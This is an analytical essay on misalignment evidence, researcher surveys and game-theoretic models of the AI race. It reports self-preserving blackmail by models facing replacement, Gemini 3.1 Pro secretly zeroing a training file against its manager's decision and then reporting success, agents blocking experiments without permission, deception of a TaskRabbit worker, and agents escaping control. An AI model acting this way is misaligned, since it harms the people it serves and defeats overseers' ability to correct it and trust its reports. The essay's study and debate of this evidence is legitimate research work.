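Telling people what their colleagues think can reveal hidden concern only if the colleagues are concerned. Many well-informed people are not worried about misalignment, though they have read about the same experiments as people who are. The danger can't be common knowledge in a group that includes people who aren't worried about it.

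One explanation for the split is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion. A rival explanation is that the doubters are right to be unimpressed, because the evidence is weak or comes from people who gain if others believe them.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the classic experiment on motivated reasoning. It involved 48 Stanford students, half of them firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Afterwards,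 each side reported holding its original view more strongly.

The biased ratings have replicated well, but the hardening of views has not. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people. Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than the other, almost exactly as in 1979, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Participants also said their views had hardened. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and earlier replications that measured opinions before and after found no hardening.

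The original experiment also had no control group, since every student saw the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other people to read different mixtures, and found that supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they read. They found the same pattern in an experiment on the American minimum wage, where videos in favour of a higher minimum raised Republicans' preferred minimum by about 80 cents an hour, and videos against it lowered Democrats' preferred minimum by about $1.40.

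A person can call a study badly done and still be persuaded by it a little. A sceptic who dismisses an experiment on misalignment and a believer who praises it may both become slightly more worried, but they will still disagree because their views were far apart to begin with.

Reading about AI can change opinions too, though not always the ones that matter here. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the questions about testing differed before and after. It was unclear whether they had become more inclined to think that humans could lose control of AI.

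### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea on climate change and crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and read about a policy for dealing with it. Only 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. The Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. But people on the left reacted similarly on crime, where supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

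These experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). Campbell and Kay later contributed to *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten ways of presenting climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. A 33-point swing among fewer than 200 people therefore looks too large to be typical.

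If solution aversion is real but smaller than that, it is still likely to affect how people judge evidence about AI. The proposed remedies include halting work on the most capable models and letting governments decide who may train them. An engineer with shares in a lab, or a voter who distrusts regulators, has a reason to look for flaws in the evidence, while someone who already wants to restrict technology companies has a reason to overlook them. Researchers could measure the effect by giving participants the same report of a misaligned model, then telling half of them that the remedy is a pause and the other half that it is more research funding.

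### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues a goal by harming the people it works for. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies in fictional scenarios. In the best-known one, the model could learn from a company's email that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed that person in 96 percent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

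Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made the models choose between failing and doing harm, and it described the lethal scenario as "extremely contrived". The researchers still thought that similar behaviour in models from different companies pointed to a fundamental risk. A sceptic can attribute the similarity to the study's design instead, because it is unsurprising that many models do harm when a scenario leaves no other way to succeed.

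### The parallel with ape language

The fullest criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on AI safety. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape research began with exciting stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. The earlier researchers had not asked how often an impressive combination would turn up by chance,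 or whether the animals were just signing until they got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the research on scheming:

- Much of the evidence consists of anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.
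- Many experiments lack a suitable comparison. In a study of whether models hide their abilities, researchers told the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.
- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming. A model with conflicting instructions about shutting down may sometimes keep running, which sounds sinister. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in just the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.
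- Descriptions of the results credit models with intentions that the experiments have not established. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly is not therefore likely to break anyone's kneecaps.

Summerfield and colleagues thought the blackmail study was weak evidence of how often models would do such things in less contrived situations. They also applied the charge of motivated reasoning to safety researchers, many of whom belong to a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon and may be too ready to see signs of it going wrong. Still, they wanted stricter methods because they thought the risk deserved to be taken seriously.

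Their worry about human-like language may matter less for ordinary readers than for scientists. In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, some of which used human-like language, such as saying that models "think". The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed afterwards, though years of such language could have a larger effect.

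### Replies, and the evidence from 2026

Defenders of the blackmail study can answer that it was a stress test, meant to find out whether models would resort to blackmail at all. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this and replied that a single odd result may be a fluke, like one bad line call by a tennis player. That is a fair objection to the TaskRabbit story, but not to behaviour that appears in 96 percent of trials.

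The blackmail study also included a comparison of the kind they asked for. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The pressure therefore caused the difference in behavior, though the comparison does not show how often real agents will face such pressure.

It may not matter much to a victim whether the models were "only" playing a role, since a blackmail email does its damage either way. Summerfield and colleagues granted that a capable model can be dangerous without any inclination to scheme, but they considered this danger less serious because people can tell an obedient model to behave.

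Anthropic's later research gives the critics some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little practice at acting as an agent. In the blackmail scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it had learned that AIs behave in stories. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

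The same research gives a reason for caution even when a model passes the test. Training on scenarios much like the blackmail one brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those in its training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, an AI agent at a lab has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the training ran but changed nothing, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked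 or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

Lynch and colleagues addressed some of the complaints about anecdotes by counting how often each behaviour occurred and publishing the transcripts. But they had deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warned against using the rates to rank models. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

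Cases that nobody staged are harder to call contrived. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. In 2026, agents also escaped OpenAI's control without following a researcher's script.

### When doubt is reasonable

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and lobbies governments on how to regulate them. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that suit it. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that people should be sceptical of anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they assess.

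Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI agents would sabotage their users' work in ordinary use. The reader then sees a report of tests in which agents did so. To update, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such a report if the danger is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real.

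| Source of the report | Chance of the report if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 8 to 4 | 67 percent |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33 percent |

A source with a stake in the conclusion can be less convincing even if it doesn't lie. It could try many scenarios and publish the most alarming result, which it might well find whether or not the danger was real.

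Prior beliefs matter as well. A reader who began at 2 percent would reach only about 14 percent after the neutral report. Two people who trust the same source and reason correctly can therefore end up at 67 and 14 percent. Prior beliefs may also justify some of the bias in the death-penalty experiment, since a study that contradicts a lot of good evidence is more likely to contain a mistake.

It is hard to know whether a lab gains or loses by reporting misalignment in its own models. A report that a company's product blackmails people could hurt sales, so readers might trust it more than they would trust praise. But it also makes the product sound powerful, and it could encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A reader who thinks mainly of lost sales will find the report more credible than one who thinks mainly of regulation.

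Someone who reasonably distrusts labs' warnings should also distrust their reassurances, because labs profit when people believe their models are safe too. Someone who discounts only the warnings is probably engaging in motivated reasoning. The same is probably true of someone whose doubts don't change after a neutral body confirms the result. Outside involvement therefore helps address reasonable distrust. One of the five researchers behind the summer 2026 study works at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also worked.

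A report creates common knowledge only if readers also know that others trust its source. If Ruth believes a lab's report but expects Omar to see it as a sales pitch, she has no reason to think it has worried him, even if he has read all of it.

### What AI researchers say they fear

AI researchers' views don't easily settle the matter, because surveys give very different impressions of what they think. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, such as AI taking over or causing human extinction. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

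The 3 percent figure for extinction leaves out another 4 percent of answers about alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately. For this reason, Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". No single worry dominated, and even the most common one came up only about three times as often as extinction.

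Another survey, in 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of 5 percent that Grace cited in 2021 came from an earlier survey in the same series.

Both kinds of result can be true. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and will almost certainly flood the internet with false stories could answer "misinformation" to the London team and "5 percent" to the other. An open question measures what people think of first, whereas a question about probability names a particular danger and gets answers even from people who had never considered it.

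O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure and varied their views are. They also noted that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. But O'Donovan's London team also takes a position, urging policymakers to deal with present harms rather than speculate about future ones, and the danger people think of first is not always the worst.

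Even asking researchers whether AI does more good than harm can miss their concern. In the London survey, only 9 percent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits. But in another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. Many of them could be seriously worried and still say the benefits are greater.

These choices affect what people believe about one another. An official or a privately worried researcher who has heard only that 3 percent of researchers put extinction first may conclude that hardly any take it seriously. Both surveys were also done before the blackmail study and the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show how researchers responded to either.

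Some experts may be unconvinced because they have not come across the main arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. For example, a system built to cure a disease could do more with extra computers and nothing once shut down. People who know this argument see a model that resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement as confirmation of a prediction, while others may see it as a strange story from a laboratory. But worry may also lead people to learn the argument, since those who already fear AI are more likely to read about it.

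## When does shared recognition of a danger let rivals hold back?

Suppose every frontier lab and government accepted that racing to build more capable AI could end in disaster, and each knew the others accepted it. Whether they would stop racing depends on what each could gain by racing while the others held back. Game theorists use two simple games to show how much this matters.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

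Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both talked. Two labs are in the same position if their payoffs look like this, where higher numbers are better and the first number in each pair is Lab 1's:

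| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab 2 holds back, Lab 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab 2 races, Lab 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Lab 1 should therefore race in either case, and so should Lab 2. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

If the labs play this game only once, common knowledge does not stop them from racing. Both can know the whole table, including the harm that racing does, and discuss it openly. Even if Lab 1 is certain that Lab 2 will hold back, Lab 1 will still race, because racing gives it 4 and holding back gives it 3.

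The stag hunt is about two hunters who are out of contact. Together they can bring down a stag, and either can catch smaller game alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone will probably go hungry. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the first table produces a game of this kind:

| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Lab 1 races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now each lab wants to do whatever the other does. Both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by switching alone. With these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Two labs that both want restraint and have no wish to cheat can still race because each expects the other to. Common knowledge could change those expectations and therefore the outcome.

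### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues, who also work at RAND, modeled two countries racing to develop AGI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

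If a country's rival stays at the baseline, speeding up raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings the cost c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is larger.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. Speeding up against a slower rival is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, before subtracting the cost.

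| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Faster | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Faster | Baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Faster | Faster | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. When c is 3, both holding back is stable, and so is both racing. If the rival holds back with probability q, a country's expected payoff is then 6q + 1(1 − q) from holding back and 5q + 3(1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better only if q is above two thirds.

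In general, q has to exceed (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If c were 10, a one-in-five chance that the rival holds back would be enough. If c were 2.1, a country would need to be 95 percent sure. A greater danger lowers the confidence a country needs, but in this model the country always needs some, because if the rival speeds up, both countries suffer the harm anyway and the one that held back has only lowered its own chance of winning.

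Nobody knows the true values of A, B and c. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might set A at 100, and then c would have to be above 24.5 for restraint to be stable. The model can't settle whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does show that people who disagree about that are disagreeing about these values.

### How likely does disaster have to be?

The same comparison can be made with the probability of doom, meaning a disaster such as human extinction. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, and let D be the (negative) value of doom, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligent AI. If one side builds while the other pauses, it wins with probability 1 − p and causes doom with probability p. Breaking the pause is therefore worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, which is negative if

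p > W / (W + |D|).

Above that threshold, a mutual pause is stable. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The harm of losing the race does not appear in the formula, because a side whose rival has paused isn't about to lose, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose the probability of doom is 20 percent, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the two sides are equally likely to win if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent. So a country that dreads its rival's victory may still be in a stag hunt, but it needs more trust in its rival to hold back.

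This calculation assumes that the first superintelligent AI settles the outcome for everyone, and that doom is no more likely when both sides race than when one does. It also depends on how leaders value the outcomes, and there are several reasons to doubt the low thresholds:

- Winning may be worth more to the people who decide than it is to everyone else. A leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing may see a fast race as the only chance of a much longer life. If winning is as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.
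- Losing may not be very bad if the winner shares most of the loser's values. This makes it easier to risk a pause, but if doom is also unlikely, both sides may prefer a race to a pause.
- If the loser's AI could also go wrong later, the second side to build adds to the danger. A side that thought doom likely enough might then pause even if its rival did not.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which both players can prefer a race. Two players who always develop safely have an expected total payoff of 59 each. Two who never do have an expected payoff of 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. When the risk of disaster is below about 13 percent, both are better off racing, so they have no better outcome to coordinate on.

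### Models that disagree

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares racing with a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. Pausing while a rival races can therefore still reduce the danger, because the state that pauses might win anyway.

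For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the formulas give an outcome that depends on the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe win would be. If the ratio is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the stag hunt begins at about 0.8.

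But suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88 percent of the time if both chose the same policy. If loss of control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard's only real hope is to overtake while the leader is being careful. More trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader would pause.

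Roussel and colleagues argued that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, so a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and safety summits, which show concern but not how officials weigh it against winning. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

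Other models describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misalignment as a future one. The score leaves out disaster, so no amount of danger could make a country in the model stop. Some governments may think this way, but the result follows directly from that omission.

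Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argued that racing remains the dominant choice even though leading researchers warn of extinction, and that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is difficult to inspect and has many civilian uses. As evidence, Dasdan cited the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But drones do not threaten to destroy the side that builds them, as AI might, and that threat could turn the AI race into a stag hunt.

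Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding the chance of first strikes makes the outcome worse, but adding a risk of catastrophe that builds up over time could make cooperation possible. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, the risk of catastrophe does not deter the racers at all.

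### Why knowing the danger is not enough

Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries have the same information and agree about the prize and the danger. So when c is 3, the countries in their model can keep racing even though both understand the danger perfectly. They may not reach the outcome that is best for both, because each wants it only if the other chooses it too, and the fact that it is better for both doesn't give either a reason to expect that. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* discusses this difficulty.

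Real countries are also unsure how worried their rivals are. Suppose both put c at 3, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other puts it at 1. A country that put it at 1 would race regardless. So each country can be at most 60 percent sure that the other will hold back, which is less than the two thirds it needs, and both race. In this case the missing knowledge is the obstacle, and an open exchange of views could remove it.

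Such an exchange could also change how serious each country thinks the danger is. A government that put c at 1 might raise its estimate on learning that a well-informed rival was alarmed. If the new estimate was above 2, the government would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. This benefit doesn't require common knowledge, since a private report from a trusted source could also produce it.

A private report would do less to solve the problem of trust, just as Ruth and Omar, the two worried senators, remained unsure of each other after an aide spoke privately to each of them. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how hard this problem can be to solve.

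The senators could face a version of Rubinstein's game in which an AI bill has no hope with probability 51 percent and can pass with probability 49 percent, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof*. If the bill has no hope, endorsing it would only hurt them. If it can pass, it will do so only if both endorse it, and a senator who endorses it alone loses more than they would have gained from its passing.

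Only Ruth finds out which situation they are in. If the bill can pass, her phone automatically sends a message to Omar's. His phone confirms receipt, and hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

1. If Omar receives nothing, the bill is almost certainly hopeless, because that has a chance of 0.51, while the chance that it can pass and Ruth's message got lost is only 0.0049. He stays quiet.
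2. If Ruth sends a message and gets no confirmation, either her message got lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or Omar's reply did, which had a 0.99 percent chance. It is slightly more likely that Omar heard nothing and will stay quiet. Since endorsing the bill alone would cost her more than success would bring, she stays quiet too.
3. If Omar receives her message and replies but hears nothing more, he faces the same odds. His reply probably got lost, in which case Ruth will stay quiet, so he does as well.

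The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither senator ever endorses the bill, even though the phones send 100 messages on average before one gets lost. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once. Officials and lab heads who discuss AI in twos and threes could have a similar difficulty.

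People can coordinate without perfect common knowledge, though. *Beyond unison*, a paper about group music-making, summarises formal work showing that they can do so almost as well if everyone is nearly sure of something, nearly sure that everyone else is nearly sure, and so on. An announcement to a full room can achieve this even if someone might, with a small probability, not have been listening, but the phones cannot, because whoever sent the last message always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message never arrived.

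### Experiments with a loudspeaker

People in experiments are less cautious than Rubinstein's players, but they respond strongly to common knowledge. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues reported the main evidence in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Their four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

The participants played in pairs as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or they could make hot dogs and buns to sell together, which paid more on good days if both did it. The researchers varied what the players knew about the day's conditions:

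- With private knowledge, a player knew that working together would pay but had no idea what the partner knew.
- With shared knowledge, a player also knew that the partner had heard the news. In one version, the player knew that the partner knew this as well.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 percent of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly lower figures for the first two, about 10 percent and just under half.

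In the RAND example with c at 3, a country that thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of holding back would race, while one that put the chance at 85 percent would hold back. With more players, even 85 percent may not be enough. If each of five labs independently had an 85 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.85⁵, or about 44 percent.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. De Freitas and colleagues describe studies in which people imagining themselves as hunters were more likely to pursue the large animal when a public smoke signal announced it than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages. In their own first study, participants thought a character had grounds for endless layers of mutual knowledge 63 percent of the time when two people had witnessed an event together, but also 23 percent of the time when one had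 learned of it without the other's knowledge. A lab head could make the same mistake after a private conversation and hold back, relying on an understanding that the rival did not share.

The butcher and the baker had an easier problem than rival labs or countries do. They trusted the loudspeaker and agreed about what the news meant. Neither had anything to gain by misleading the other, since the profit from working alone was the same whatever the partner did. In the RAND example, a country that races gets 5 if its rival holds back and only 3 if the rival races too. So a country that secretly intended to race would still want its rival to believe it would hold back, and would promise restraint as readily as an honest country. A public promise makes it common knowledge that the country made the promise, but not that the country will keep it.

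### Watching what the rival does

Rivals who can see each other's actions do not have to rely on promises, and may even escape a prisoner's dilemma. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races once. The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Both will race in that round whatever happens earlier, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is no known last round, the threat can work, provided both care enough about the future.

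The arrival of AGI would end the game, but nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues let it arrive in each round with a fixed probability h. Suppose income before AGI does not depend on a country's pace, and both countries hold back until one speeds up, after which both race. Their condition for restraint then becomes c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B). With the earlier numbers and c at 1, which make the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, both countries can hold back as long as h is below 50 percent, because a country that speeds up first gets only one round's head start before its rival responds, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. Restraint is harder if AGI seems close, or if the faster pace brings in more money before AGI arrives.

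Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits, and can either race or advance only as fast as safety does (pacing).

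The firms' behavior depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing from a tie cannot last, because either firm gains by breaking away. Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races, because the danger depends on whichever firm is in front. If the firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone, because its rival would take the lead.

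With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by letting the rival catch up first. The leader therefore races, even though slowing down would reduce its payoff by only 1.5 percent. If the rival were following the pacing strategy, the same leader would slow down.

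Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. A firm can build more capable models internally and release them later, gaining a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh calculated how long this discovery can be delayed before pacing fails. With the same values, a constant hazard and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, but below the lower cutoff, even full openness would not stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

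Abraham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about countries. If the United States and China both judged that the danger outweighed the advantage of being first, they would have a reason to cooperate. To do so, they would need reliable ways to establish common knowledge and to verify that each was keeping its commitments. Verification alone would not help two countries in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since it would only confirm that both were racing.

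## Can recognising the danger speed up the race?

In the RAND game, a greater danger makes restraint easier, because each country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. But a government that hears AI could destroy humanity may instead conclude that AI is immensely powerful and that it must build it before its rivals do. If most governments reason this way, publicising the danger will speed up the race.

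### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, so they respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right but often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

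According to Jervis, the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of cooperating while the other side cheats. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a more vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat, even if it would much rather cooperate. Trusting the rival's present leaders doesn't remove this fear, since they may change their minds or lose power.

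Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. When OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in 2026, a general could see evidence of hacking skill in what a safety researcher would call a failure of control. Other evidence makes AI look less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage in a simulated lab mainly showed that the model was unreliable, and armies don't want weapons that secretly ignore orders. A warning is therefore more likely to speed up the race if it convinces governments that AI is powerful but not that it is hard to control.

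### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

David Tan, a finance researcher, put the case that fear does not slow the race into mathematical form in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, and whichever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces value V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it is misaligned, and each state loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

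- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state wants to deploy first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels. If S is less than half, what remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the disaster does not appear in this condition. It does matter to whether deploying AGI is worth the risk at all, which requires the leader's payoff to be above zero:

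V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that the cost I is 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and the AGI has an even chance of being aligned (π = 0.5).

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each state wants to deploy first if V is above | 2 | 2 |
| Deploying is worth the risk to the leader if V is above | 12 | 102 |
| Deploying is worth the risk to both states together if V is above | 22 | 202 |

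When D is 10 and V is between 2 and 12, each state would rather deploy first than let the other do so, even though deploying leaves it worse off than if nobody had AGI. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse (D = 100) leaves the lower end of the range at 2 but raises the upper end from 12 to 102.

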